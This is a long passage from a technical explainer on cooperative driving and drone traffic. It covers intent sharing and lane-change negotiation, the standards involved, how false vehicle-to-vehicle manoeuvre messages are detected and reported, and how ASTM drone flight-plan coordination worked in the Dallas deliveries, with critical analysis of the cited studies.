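The baseline, a constant-speed forecast, was weak. If a car in the next lane accelerates gently, at 1 metre per second squared, after 5 seconds it is 12.5 metres ahead of its forecast position. This error is larger than the 9 metres that B's braking creates. The researchers got similar results with a constant-acceleration forecast. But neither forecast accounts for the fact that a car closing on a slow lorry will soon brake or pull out, which any experienced driver would expect.

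The two forecasts also covered different areas. The constant-speed version included only A's immediate neighbours, while the intent-sharing version covered 500 metres ahead. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the longer range rather than from knowing the plans, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The intent-sharing case was also close to ideal. The researchers generated the planned trajectories with the same rules of motion that the simulator then used to drive the vehicles, so the plans came true almost perfectly. The exceptions occurred when traffic beyond 500 metres interfered, which caused most of the remaining failures. On a real road, a car may misjudge its own position or have to change its plan when a human driver cuts in. The reported gains are best read as roughly the most that intent sharing could add, measured against a poor alternative.

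Negotiations almost never failed in these simulations either. The radio was reliable, and a car refused only if it was already busy with another manoeuvre, which was rare because the simulations kept manoeuvres at least 500 metres apart. Real cars would probably refuse more often. Häfner and colleagues expect automated cars to accept only manoeuvres that suit what their passengers are doing. Someone asleep may tolerate less braking than someone on the phone, and a passenger in a hurry may not want to make room for another car.

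Experiments with real vehicles have covered simpler situations. In the Michigan merging test by Wang and colleagues, only one car shared its intent and the cars did not negotiate. Sergei Avedisov, who works at a Toyota research laboratory, co-wrote both that study and the motorway simulations, so the two are not fully independent evidence. A group at Ulm University has driven cooperating cars in public traffic. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (Mertens and Buchholz, 2025) reports that the group's simulations and test drives showed shorter waits and higher throughput at junctions without traffic lights. However, a central computer arranged the manoeuvres, so the drives did not test whether two cars can agree on a lane change by themselves.

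### Asking a different car for room

In the 2025 simulations, A could request a gap only from the car immediately behind it in the target lane. If that car is much faster than A, it is the wrong one to ask, because it would have to brake hard to stay behind. It could instead drive past A, and the car following it could open a gap for A to move into.

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested this idea in a 2026 paper. Car A first checked whether the nearest car could help and, if not, checked the second, third and fourth cars in turn. The rest of the protocol stayed the same. This matters in practice because neither ETSI nor SAE specifies how a car should choose its partner.

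Adding the second car clearly increased the number of coordinated lane changes, while the success rate stayed about the same. The nearest car was the partner in 70–80% of cases and the second car in 20–30%. If A would not have made any of the second car's manoeuvres with the nearest car instead, they increased the total by 25–43%. The third car accounted for about 0.5%, and A never chose the fourth. An obstacle in the right-hand lane raised the third car's share to about 1%.

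Distant cars rarely helped because the cars planned only 5 seconds ahead, and average speeds in neighbouring lanes were too similar for a gap far behind car A to reach the car in that time.

This method depends more on declared plans than the original does, because coordination with the second car starts earlier and a small change in speed by any vehicle in between can spoil the gap. The researchers again assumed that all vehicles shared their plans, so the stable success rate may not hold in traffic where many vehicles don't.

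### Traffic in which few cars transmit

For many years, most cars on the road will not be able to negotiate. If a share p of cars can, and they are spread evenly through traffic, the chance that both cars in a lane change can negotiate is p². That is 1% when one car in ten has the technology and 16% when four in ten do. At one in ten, an early buyer would find a suitable partner only one time in ten. Häfner and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people have little reason to buy the feature until many others have it.

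They discuss several ways to handle the early period, when few cars can cooperate. Manufacturers could build in the hardware early and activate the feature with a software update once enough cars have the hardware. Roadside computers could relay messages over the mobile network to cars without direct V2V radio, although relaying through several manufacturers' servers may be too slow. Road authorities could reserve lanes for cooperating cars, but while few cars could use those lanes, this would take space from everyone else and probably cause jams.

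Mertens and Buchholz measured how the benefits grow with the share of cooperating cars. They simulated five urban junctions, seven roundabouts and a road narrowing, with a mix of human-driven and cooperating automated cars. Roadside sensors tracked all the vehicles, and a nearby computer decided the order in which the cooperating cars should cross. It sent each of them either the earliest time it could enter the shared area or the latest time it could leave. If a car rejected its instructions, the computer cancelled the manoeuvre for every car and planned again.

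They also tested a simpler system that did not change the crossing order. The computer only told each cooperating car which of the other cooperating cars would not cross its path. Without this information, a car has to assume that the others will take whichever route conflicts most with its own. The table compares each system with a baseline of no cooperation at the same share of automated cars.

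| Share of cooperating cars | What the computer did | Average waiting time | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Shared route information | −7% | +1% |
| 40% | Also arranged the crossing order | −13% | +3% |
| 100% | Shared route information | −23% | +7% |
| 100% | Also arranged the crossing order | −65% | +19% |

Waiting times first fell by more than 10% when 40% of the cars cooperated, and even then the average wait fell only from 4.6 to 4.0 seconds. When all cars cooperated, it fell from 5.1 to 1.8 seconds. Close encounters, in which one car entered the shared area less than a second after another left it, were no more common when the computer arranged the order.

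Sharing route information alone is similar to intent sharing, since cars receive each other's plans but no car has to change course. In these simulations, it produced about half of the reduction in waiting time when 40% of cars cooperated, but only about a third when all of them did. The larger reductions required many cars that would also give way when asked.

These figures do not apply directly to motorway lane changes. A central computer with its own sensors can detect cars that do not transmit, whereas two cars negotiating on a motorway have only their own sensors and the messages they receive. The simulations also included only ten vehicles at a time. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues did not vary the share of cars that transmit, so their work has no comparable figures.

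### Standards and deployment

In March 2023, SAE published J3186, the first edition of its standard for manoeuvre coordination. According to Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, the standard makes intent sharing optional. A carmaker whose cars negotiate individual manoeuvres could therefore follow it without having them regularly broadcast their planned trajectories.

Europe has moved more slowly. ETSI's 2024 report is a preliminary study that collects use cases, possible requirements and message formats from research projects, but sets no binding rules. The specification itself, TS 103 561, has been in preparation for years. Correa, Alms and colleagues described ETSI's work on the service in about 2019, in *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving*. In January 2026, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in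 Scenarios* presented an implementation of the messages but still called the standard "ongoing". Molina-Masegosa and colleagues described it as unfinished in June 2026.

ETSI has made more progress with its existing awareness message. The Release 2 version published in May 2026 has an optional field for a car's predicted path. ETSI recommends sending the path about once a second, and sooner only if it has changed in a significant and potentially critical way. Older receivers can ignore the new field and still read the rest of the message. Cars could therefore start sharing their paths before the separate standard for manoeuvre coordination is ready.

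A predicted path can be either a declared plan or an estimate. An automated car can transmit the path its planning software has selected. In a car with a human driver, the software has to predict what the driver will do, perhaps from the route in the navigation system. ETSI's 2024 report warns that drivers may depart from that route by choice or by mistake. A receiver should therefore treat an automated car's path as more reliable than that of a car with a human driver, even though both use the same field.

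Regional differences are a further obstacle. Häfner and colleagues suggest intent sharing as a common minimum, with every car broadcasting its plan for the next 3 to 5 seconds. Cars without a shared negotiation protocol could then still understand each other's plans. The researchers, two of whom worked at BMW, thought this might deliver much of the benefit.

They reported in 2023 that more and more carmakers were announcing V2V features, especially in China, but that these features only warned human drivers. Negotiated manoeuvres were further off. It was also unclear who would be liable if car A caused an accident by acting only on messages from car B. Germany had settled a related question for automated parking by making the operator of the car park's system liable for accidents that happen while the system is directing the car.

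### Could better prediction make broadcasting unnecessary?

An opponent of intent sharing could argue that carmakers should invest in better prediction instead. Onboard prediction works for every vehicle in view, including old cars and bicycles, and it helps the first buyer even if no other car has it. It needs no shared standard or radio channel, and a car that ignores radio messages cannot be misled by false ones. Cars will need good prediction anyway, because for a long time most of the traffic around them will not transmit. And if intent sharing has clearly outperformed only constant-speed forecasts, better prediction software might provide most of the same benefit.

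Models trained on recorded traffic predict better than simpler ones. Mertens and Buchholz trained small neural networks on drone recordings and compared them with a standard model of driver behaviour. For forecasts 10 seconds ahead, the typical position error fell from 30.5 to 20.9 metres at roundabouts, but only from 17.5 to 16.5 metres at ordinary junctions. The networks predicted the correct crossing order in 84% of scenes at junctions and 78% at roundabouts. Larger networks would probably do better, and 5-second forecasts for a motorway lane change are easier, but with errors this large, messages from other cars could still improve predictions considerably.

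ETSI points out that sensors cannot observe another road user's chosen route. Two cars may approach a motorway exit in the same lane and at the same speed, though one plans to leave and the other to continue. Until one starts to move over, even the best predictor can only estimate how likely each is to leave. A short message about the intended route removes most of this uncertainty.

Prediction also cannot replace a request. Even a perfect forecast might only show A that B will keep its speed and leave no gap. A could signal and wait to see whether B reacts, as human drivers do, but a request lets it ask for one second of braking and get B's answer within a second.

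The case for regular broadcasts is less certain than the case for requests, because better prediction could replace some of what the broadcasts provide. A fair test would give a learned predictor the same 500-metre view as the intent-sharing cars and add realistic errors to the plans those cars broadcast. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues did neither, so their results do not show how much intent sharing would add to a good predictor.

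## False manoeuvre messages between cars and how they are caught

The simulated cars in the lane-change studies never sent false plans, but a car on a real road has to allow for receiving them. Its first protection is the digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute the signature from the message. It also identifies a certificate, issued by a recognised authority, that contains the matching public key. The receiver can use the public key to check that the certificate's holder sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. The certificate also lists the kinds of message its holder may send.

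None of this shows that the content is true. A car can send a validly signed message that it will brake when it has no plan to do so. Engineers call such a sender an insider because it holds valid certificates. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), the European standard for reporting false messages, defines misbehaviour to include faulty cars as well as malicious ones. The difference hardly matters to the receiver at first, because a gap that doesn't exist is equally dangerous either way. Receivers use a set of checks called misbehaviour detection to spot and report false content from authenticated senders.

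An attacker without certificates can also make an honest car send a false plan by fooling its sensors, as Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022) point out in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*. The car plans around something that isn't there, then signs the plan and broadcasts it.

### One car that poses as several

If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow its journeys. Cars therefore switch between short-lived certificates called pseudonyms. If several pseudonyms are valid at the same time, an attacker can use them together to make one car appear to be several, which is called a Sybil attack. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) describes one version in which the invented cars simulate a traffic jam, and another in which they replay old data to spoil neighbouring cars' trajectory predictions.

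An attacker can fake both sides of a manoeuvre negotiation by using one identity to request a gap and another to agree, so nearby cars receive messages that appear to come from two vehicles coordinating a lane change. A single car that kept faking manoeuvres could block negotiated lane changes along about a kilometre of motorway under the 500-metre spacing rule in the simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues.

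### Sixteen attacks on one standard

Monteuuis and co-authors at the chip maker Qualcomm examined SAE J3186 in 2022, before SAE published its first edition. They listed 16 attacks and rated each high, medium or low on three criteria: how easily an attacker could reproduce it, how much harm it could do, and how hard it would be to detect. The overall risk was the rating that at least two criteria shared, or medium if all three differed. Eight attacks were rated high risk, one medium and seven low.

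| High-risk attack | Main effect | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Request and accept invented manoeuvres under several pseudonyms | Nearby cars cannot manoeuvre | Look for the cars with a camera |
| Fill a request with invented participants and steps | Receivers take longer to process it | Look for the cars with a camera |
| Propose steps that overlap in space and time | Collision | Compare the steps |
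| Set a maximum speed far above the limit | Cars drive dangerously fast | Compare with the speed limit and other traffic |
| Set a minimum speed far below the limit | Cars drive dangerously slowly | Compare with the speed limit and other traffic |
| Declare a manoeuvre lasting over a minute | Other cars cannot start one | Cap the duration |
| Refuse every request | Traffic flows less efficiently | Count refusals |
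| Ignore some requests | Nearby cars cannot manoeuvre | Report evidence that the car can transmit |

Five of the eight obstruct or delay other cars without directly endangering anyone. J3186 makes obstruction easy because a manoeuvre may involve several cars, and a single refusal ends the negotiation for all of them.

Using three criteria adds less than it seems to, because the overall risk equals the harm rating for all 16 attacks, and the researchers rated 15 of them as easy to reproduce. One attack, a plausible but wrong vehicle width, has three different ratings and should be medium risk by the paper's own rule, but the paper lists it as low. The ratings are expert judgements, and the researchers did not measure how often their proposed checks would work.

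In the paper's main example, one sender deceives two cars. It agrees with car A on a manoeuvre that ends at a certain place and time, then separately agrees with car B on one that ends at the same place and time. Each negotiation looks normal to the car involved, but A and B are now driving towards the same piece of road.

The harm a false message can do depends on what A and B can do without cooperation. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* (2016) argues that it does little harm if the car can fall back on a non-cooperative mode, as adaptive cruise control can with its own radar. Without a fallback, the same message is a safety problem. In the lane changes of the previous section, A's sensors confirm the gap before A moves, so most lies would only cause delays. False messages are much more dangerous in automated overtaking on a two-way road, because the car may need to know about traffic that it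 cannot see.

### What each check catches and misses

A receiver can check whether a message is physically plausible and reject it on its content alone. A message that describes a manoeuvre ending before it starts, or a car wider than its lane, must be an error or a lie. This check takes little computation and works on the first message, but it misses any false message with plausible values. It can also reject honest messages. For example, a rule that rejects speeds above the limit would flag an ambulance on an emergency call.

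Other cars can check a declared manoeuvre against the sender's later awareness messages, which report its position and speed. If a car declares that it will slow down but these messages show a constant speed, it has not followed its plan. ETSI's standard already has similar checks for hazard warnings. For example, a car that warns of a slowdown to 30 km/h should not report immediately afterwards that it is driving at more than 60 km/h.

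Plans need much tighter limits than that. The braking that B announces for a lane change lowers its speed by only 6% at 120 km/h. A check that allows a factor-of-two error would not detect that B had failed to brake, while a very tight one would flag truthful messages over small errors. The check also works only after the planned manoeuvre should have started, and it misses a car that falsifies its position messages to match its plan.

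**The receiver's own sensors and map** catch that last kind of sender, as long as it is in view. A camera or radar can show that a car is not where it claims to be, and a map can show that a requested lane does not exist. But sensors can't see round a bend or past a lorry, and they can't expose a false plan before the sender departs from it.

Small lies are also harder to spot. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested a related system in which cars share what their sensors detect. A cross-check between cars caught 14–73% of cruder fabrications but only 5–13% of attacks that shifted an object slightly in each frame, because the object stayed within the area where the other cars expected it.

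A receiver can compare the steps in a request and refuse if two of them put different cars in the same place at the same time. This check misses the overlap in the Qualcomm example if the sender addresses A and B separately, because neither car has both requests. If A and B regularly broadcast their planned trajectories, each could see the conflict in the other's new plan. This is a safety argument for requiring intent sharing.

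Monteuuis and colleagues suggest flagging a car that declines several requests within about 5 seconds, or that always declines requests from the same sender. This would catch a crude saboteur, but it would also flag a heavy lorry that cannot brake comfortably or a car with a sleeping passenger. A saboteur can avoid being flagged by refusing only some requests, staying silent or switching to a new pseudonym, which resets the count.

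### Detection rates

There are still no standards for detecting false manoeuvre messages. In 2022, Monteuuis and colleagues noted that ETSI's draft left these messages to a later version. The January 2026 edition has report formats for awareness messages, hazard warnings and the American basic safety message, but none for manoeuvre messages. Some existing checks, such as the one for implausible speed, would carry over unchanged. A January 2024 patent, *Misbehavior detection in a vehicle-to-everything (V2X) maneuver coordination message*, describes testing manoeuvre messages both in the receiving car and on a central computer that looks for contradictions between messages from many cars.

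Research has also concentrated on the older messages. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (November 2026) presents a simulator with 76 ready-made attacks. The attacks it describes falsify awareness messages and hazard warnings. Tests on real cars are recent. In September 2025, the French research institute IRT SystemX reported in *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* what it called the first demonstration of detecting malicious V2V application data on a real vehicle.

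The most relevant detection rates come from platoons, groups of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. *Attention in Motion* (Kalogiannis, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that rule-based and statistical checks raise many false alarms in platoons. *AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025), a related study by the same group, trained a neural network on simulated platoons of six or seven vehicles, some of which were joining or leaving. One insider falsified its position, speed or acceleration, and in the subtlest attacks changed all three together so that they remained physically consistent. The network examined one second of movement data at a time.

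The paper's headline result is an F1 score of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This score averages over honest and false data, and most of the data were honest. The general model's raw counts look worse. When it made a decision every half second, it caught 93% of the time steps affected by an attack but also flagged 13% of the honest ones. A third of its alarms were false, even though attacks affected 22% of the data. If attacks affected only one time step in a thousand, which would still be a lot on a public road, over 99% of the alarms would be false.

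A car could respond to an alarm from such a detector by keeping a slightly larger distance for a few seconds, since a false alarm would then do little harm, but a single alarm would not justify taking another car off the network. These figures are also for data about present movement. A detector for declared plans would probably do worse, because it would have to allow for honest changes of plan.

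*Securing cooperative vehicular platooning* (2025) describes an attack that is closer to a false plan. The attacker completes the radio procedure for joining a platoon but never drives into its place, so the other vehicles keep a gap open for it. The paper proposes combining consistency checks with physical challenges that a newcomer must pass on the road before the platoon treats it as a member.

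### Reports and revocation

A car that detects a false message can ignore it, but the sender can still mislead others. The car may therefore send a report to a central body, which ETSI calls the Misbehaviour Authority. The report contains the suspicious messages with their signatures, the checks they failed and, where needed, the map data or sensor readings that contradict them. The car signs and encrypts the report, then uploads it when it has a connection, perhaps hours later at a charging station or in a garage.

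A signature stops the sender from denying that it sent a message, though it does not prove that the message was true. If a car's signed plan contradicts its own signed position messages, the authority can establish the contradiction without trusting the car that reported it.

Reports that rely on the reporter's sensors are weaker evidence, because the reporter may be lying. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour detection* (2022), a white paper from an industry association, also counts sending false data to the authority as misbehaviour. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) simulated two cars that conspired to discredit an honest roadside unit. With well-chosen thresholds, the system detected the conspiracy in about 70% of cases, and the conspiracy succeeded in 5.7–11.7%.

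If the authority concludes that a car is at fault, it can order a software update, send someone to inspect the car or act against its certificates. ETSI distinguishes between a revocation list, which goes to all cars so that they distrust messages signed with the listed certificates, and a denylist, which goes only to the bodies that issue certificates. Under a denylist, the car gets no new certificates but can keep using those it has until they expire.

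Privacy protections make false messages harder to catch. ETSI requires reports to be designed so that the authority cannot link a car's pseudonyms to its long-term identity. But an investigator needs that link to show that five suspicious cars are really one, or to block a car under all its pseudonyms. ETSI's example design lets investigators request it from other parts of the system. The more easily they can get it, the less the pseudonyms protect honest drivers. Pseudonyms can also hide a false plan from other cars: if a car changed its pseudonym after announcing a plan, the position messages that contradict the plan would seem to come from a different car.

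### A sender that changes its mind

Suppose car B is about to overtake car A and take the last space in the queue for a motorway exit. A asks B to make room for a lane change that A does not plan to make. B agrees and brakes, losing about 9 metres. A then cancels the manoeuvre and reaches the queue first.

None of the checks above would catch A. Its request was plausible, its position messages were true and no manoeuvres overlapped. J3186 also allows any participant to cancel during a manoeuvre, for example because of a flat tyre. Only A's declared intention was false, and B cannot observe what A actually intends.

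Honest cars also cancel often. In *When Cooperation Should End*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that cancelled as soon as they no longer had a reason to change lanes. The other car then stopped making room. This halved the average time cars spent in unsuccessful manoeuvres, and in medium to heavy traffic it raised the number of successful ones by 5–7%. But there were more cancellations than there had been failures when cars could not cancel.

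A cheat would therefore stand out only over many manoeuvres. Suppose that honest cars cancel 20% of their manoeuvres, that cheats cancel 40%, and that one car in a hundred is a cheat. An observer would need to see about 66 manoeuvres by the same cheat, on average, to be roughly 90% sure that it was cheating. At eight manoeuvres an hour, that is more than eight hours of driving, and the car would have to keep the same pseudonym throughout or let someone link its pseudonyms. A penalty for each cancellation would instead penalise honest cars half as often as cheats, and would discourage honest cars from cancelling when they should.

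Reputation scores have a similar weakness. ETSI describes a scheme in which each car starts with a trust score of 0.5 out of 1, gains a little for each valid message and loses much more for a false one. *IPEK* (2026) considers insiders that build up a good score by reporting trivial events truthfully and lie only about important events. A car could do the same with manoeuvres by keeping many minor agreements and then breaking an important one.

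Other cars could check the reason for a cancellation more easily than the intention behind the request. If A says it cancelled because the target lane slowed down, nearby cars can see whether it did. A rule could require A to give a reason, and the authority could look for cars whose reasons often turn out to be false. Other cars could not check some reasons, such as a passenger's decision to take a later exit.

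The simplest protection is to limit what a car can gain from a false message. A gains little from its trick because, under the protocol, it can ask B only to brake gently and briefly, and B's commitment ends as soon as A cancels. If a manoeuvre required B to stop or leave its lane, A would gain more from lying, and B would have more reason to refuse unless A had already begun its own part of the manoeuvre.

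## Delivery drones that share flight plans before take-off

The operator of a delivery drone usually has the route several minutes before take-off, whereas two cars coordinating a lane change have about a second to agree. That leaves the operator time to compare the route with other operators' plans and change it if they conflict. The robots at the doorway could announce their plans and still both try to go first, but drone operators have a rule for who gives way. Among drones of equal priority, the plan filed first normally stands, and any later plan has to go around it or wait.

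The rules for exchanging these plans come from the international standards body ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21, 2021). Under the standard, each operator uses a provider, whose software files the operator's plans and compares them with those filed through other providers. Some operators, such as the delivery company Wing, run this software themselves.

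### From a route to an accepted plan

A drone's declared plan is called its operational intent. It consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. ASTM calls the blocks 4D volumes, because time is the fourth dimension. For a drone carrying lunch from a shop to a house, the outward trip might be a block above the shop from 12:00 to 12:02, a corridor from 12:01 to 12:06 and a block above the house from 12:05 to 12:08. A drone that surveys a field may declare one large block for the whole flight.

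The volumes are wider than the drone's path because no drone follows its path exactly. The route may not match the map, wind may push the drone sideways, and its estimate of its own position may be slightly wrong. The times also need slack in case the drone leaves late. Only the provider that files the plan has to work out these margins. Other providers can compare the finished volumes and times without knowing how that type of drone handles wind.

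Suppose operator A wants to fly near an area where operator B also works.

1. A's provider turns the route into volumes.
2. A's provider asks a shared discovery service which other providers have plans nearby. The service stores only the approximate location of each plan and the contact details of the provider that manages it. It uses a coarse map, so it never misses an overlapping plan but sometimes lists one that is merely close.
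3. A's provider gets the full plans directly from the providers on the list. Each plan has a version number, which changes whenever someone modifies the plan.
4. A's provider checks for conflicts. Two plans conflict if a volume from one and a volume from the other share at least one point in space and their times overlap.
5. If A's plan conflicts with B's, A's provider looks for another route or departure time. ASTM deliberately left the method open. Sometimes no solution exists, and the flight can't go ahead.
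6. A's provider files the plan with the discovery service, along with the version numbers of all the plans it checked. If B has filed or changed a plan in the meantime, A's list is out of date. The service then rejects the filing, and A's provider has to check again.

The version numbers solve a problem that the doorway robots had. If A and B try to file for the same corridor within the same second, the discovery service records one first, and the other provider's list is then out of date, so only one filing can succeed.

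The national regulator decides which flights have a higher priority and whether plans of equal priority may overlap. Operators with a lower priority must plan around higher-priority flights. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier NASA trials in which operators could also negotiate agreements to let their volumes overlap. Where the regulator forbids overlaps, an operator filing under F3548-21 needs no one's agreement. An accepted plan works like a booking, closing the airspace to anyone who files later at the same or a lower priority.

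### When a drone leaves its plan

Every operational intent is in one of five states, which tell other providers how far they can rely on it.

| State | Situation | What the volumes cover |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan has no forbidden conflicts, and the operator has not yet started the flight | The planned flight |
| Activated | The operator has started to use the planned airspace | The planned flight |
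| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes, or the operator tried to start too early, too late or in the wrong place | The planned flight, plus the area where the drone may stray |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow its plan | Only the area where the drone may go |
| Ended | The operator no longer needs the airspace | Nothing, because the provider deletes the plan |

Nonconforming and Contingent are the off-nominal states. Suppose a gust pushes A's drone out of its corridor. A's provider changes the state to Nonconforming and adds a volume covering where it expects the drone to fly until the drone recovers. The provider publishes this volume even if it overlaps B's plan, because the volume now describes what is happening. B's provider receives a notification and can ask for the drone's current position. B then decides whether to wait, change route or carry on.

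If A's drone gets back inside a conflict-free plan, the state returns to Activated. If it stays out too long, or A loses control of it, the state changes to Contingent, after which the plan can only end. In the worst case, the new volume has to cover everywhere the drone could reach with its remaining energy.

### Two kinds of conformance monitoring

ASTM defines one check on an operator's record and another on the drone in flight. The check on the record, aggregate conformance monitoring, adds up all of an operator's flights over a period. *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, by Xue, Kuo and colleagues, quotes the requirement that operators draw their volumes so that the drone is inside them for at least 95% of total flight time. If an operator regularly falls short, its provider notifies it. The operator may have drawn its volumes too small or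 misjudged how well its drones fly. This check comes too late to help anyone in the path of a stray drone.

The live check compares a drone's position reports with its volumes during the flight. It triggers the change to Nonconforming if the drone leaves those volumes or if the reports stop for too long. Some flights need a different method. For example, a drone inspecting the inside of a pylon may have no radio link, so a person may have to watch it and report whether it stays within its volumes.

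The 95% target allows a ten-minute flight to spend 30 seconds outside its volumes, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres in that time. The target also does not limit how far away the drone may be. If a drone's sideways errors follow a normal distribution and it stays in its corridor 95% of the time, it will be more than twice the corridor's half-width from the centre line only about 0.009% of the time. Another drone could meet the same target by flying perfectly for 95% of the time and far outside its corridor for the other 5%. For this reason, Xue and colleagues propose that operators also have to show how their drones' positions are distributed. They also found that providers should consider leaving buffers between volumes, since two plans can be too close even if their volumes don't touch.

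Both checks normally rely on positions that the drone reports. Other providers can request those positions only while the drone is off-nominal, so in normal flight they have to trust the provider that manages the plan. If an operator runs its own provider, the same company declares the plan, flies the drone and judges whether the drone followed it.

An honest operator can also report false positions if an attacker transmits fake satellite-navigation signals that make the drone miscalculate where it is. The drone drifts off course while its reports show it on the planned path, so the live check raises no alarm. Radar or another independent sensor could expose the error, but F3548-21 does not require one.

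### Deliveries around Dallas

Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added collisions between drones to its safety policy in 2023. Several delivery companies were about to fly over the same Dallas suburbs and needed a way to manage this risk. According to the FAA's *UFT Final Report*, the agency had tested parts of the ASTM standard with six providers from July 2022 to April 2023. Butterworth-Hayes's *One year on* gives 25 June 2024 as the date of the first operational flights with automatic coordination.

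The companies govern the system themselves, under FAA oversight. *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025), from Virginia Tech, which helped set up the system, describes an agreement with one committee for operations, another for technology, and rules for settling disputes and admitting new members. According to Unmanned Airspace, the project put conflict detection and aggregate conformance monitoring into service. Live alerts about stray drones belong to a separate part of the standard.

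The most detailed figures come from an announcement by Flytrex, a food-delivery company, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026). In January and February 2026, Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace over two suburbs, Little Elm and Wylie. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's area. Flytrex reports that the system kept all the flight plans apart, with no airspace conflicts.

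Accounts from outside the two companies are also favourable but less detailed. The FAA's administrator, Chris Rocheleau, called the system a historic first for American aviation in a statement that Virginia Tech published. Butterworth-Hayes reported no major safety incidents in the first year. However, some providers' systems had failed during qualification, which stopped other companies from getting new flights authorised. People working in the industry told him that these failures were rare.

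It is also unclear how much of the coordination was automatic at first. *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA by the non-profit research organisation CNA, states that operators around Dallas resolved conflicts manually, case by case. Flytrex says the companies' systems now adjust flights without manual coordination. Both could be true, since CNA's study came earlier.

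The absence of conflicts proves little about safety, partly because the ASTM standard defines a conflict as an overlap between two plans, and the software exists to reject such plans. A record of no conflicts therefore shows that the software worked. Flytrex's announcement also omits how often drones left their volumes, how close they came to each other and how many flights the companies had to delay.

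Traffic was also light. The 8,000 deliveries averaged about 13 an hour in each of the two suburbs, counting ten hours a day for 31 days. If each flight lasted ten minutes, as CNA assumed for deliveries in its tests, an average of about two drones were in the air over each suburb at a time.

At ten minutes each, the 8,000 flights total about 1,300 flight hours. NASA researchers have used one collision per 10,000 flight hours as an example of the risk without coordination. At that rate, the expected number of collisions would be 0.13, with an 88% chance of none, even if nobody had shared a plan. If there were no collisions, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one per 440 flight hours. The NASA researchers' target is one per 10 million flight hours.

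### How many stray drones the system can tolerate

The flights around Dallas can't show how safe plan sharing would be in heavy traffic, so researchers have to calculate it. ASTM's own analysis suggests that comparing plans before take-off makes collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often they stray from their plans. In *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, presented in January 2025, NASA's Xue, Kuo and colleagues examined how rare off-nominal flights must be for pre-flight planning to be enough without live alerts.

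The model assumes that two drones can't collide if all their volumes are valid. This is optimistic, since drones may spend 5% of their time outside, but the researchers argue that extra buffers make the remaining risk negligible. Suppose one flight in x goes off-nominal, at a random moment, and each flight has n volumes. A volume becomes invalid if the drone strays during that volume or an earlier one, so the i-th volume is invalid with probability i/(xn). To find the probability that a flight has any invalid volume, the paper multiplies the chances that each one is valid:

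1 − (1 − 1/(xn)) × (1 − 2/(xn)) × … × (1 − n/(xn))

The paper then states that this approaches 1/(2x) as n grows, but when off-nominal flights are rare, the expression is close to (n + 1)/(2x). With ten volumes this is 5.5/x, which is impossible, because flights can't have invalid volumes more often than they go off-nominal. The expression wrongly treats the volumes as independent, when a drone that strays in its third volume makes every later volume invalid too. The true probability that a flight has any invalid volume is 1/x. The figure 1/(2x) is the average share of volumes that are invalid, since a drone that strays at a random moment has on average completed half its flight.

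The paper uses 1/(2x) from there on. With m flights an hour, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of flights, and both flights in each pair must have valid volumes. The paper multiplies these probabilities together, so the chance that planning works for every pair is

(1 − 1/(2x))^(m(m − 1)).

If planning fails for any pair, the model applies the full uncoordinated risk to all traffic. To reduce an uncoordinated risk of 1 in 10,000 to a target of 1 in 10 million, planning must fail no more than 0.1% of the time. Solving for 1/x gives the second column of the table.

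| Flights per hour | Tolerable off-nominal flights in the NASA model | If each flight counts once | If a stray drone affects only its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 4.9 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The NASA figures are very strict because the model treats pairs as independent even though they share flights. A hundred flights form 4,950 pairs, and each flight belongs to 99 of them, so the formula counts the same drone's chance of straying 99 times. Counting each flight once gives the third column. (Using the correct 1/x in place of 1/(2x) would make the second and third columns twice as strict.)

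Even the figures in the third column are too pessimistic, because one stray drone affects only the pairs it belongs to. Among 100 flights, that is 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%, and the other drones' plans still keep them apart from each other. If only the affected pairs lose their protection, the tolerable rate stays at about 1 in 1,000 however many drones are flying.

Busy airspace still needs extra care. The fourth column keeps the uncoordinated risk at 1 in 10,000, but more traffic would raise it. Xue and colleagues also tried a risk of 1 in 100 for more complex traffic, which lowers the tolerable rate in the fourth column to 1 in 100,000. They are still right that denser traffic needs either fewer stray drones or live alerts about them, but their figure of 1 in 5 million comes mostly from how they counted pairs.

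At 13 flights an hour, roughly the traffic in each Dallas suburb, the NASA formula allows about one off-nominal flight in 78,000. Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 flights in the two months, about a tenth of that number. At the more lenient rate of 1 in 1,000, about eight off-nominal flights would have been acceptable, so the companies could test themselves against that rate by publishing how many they had.

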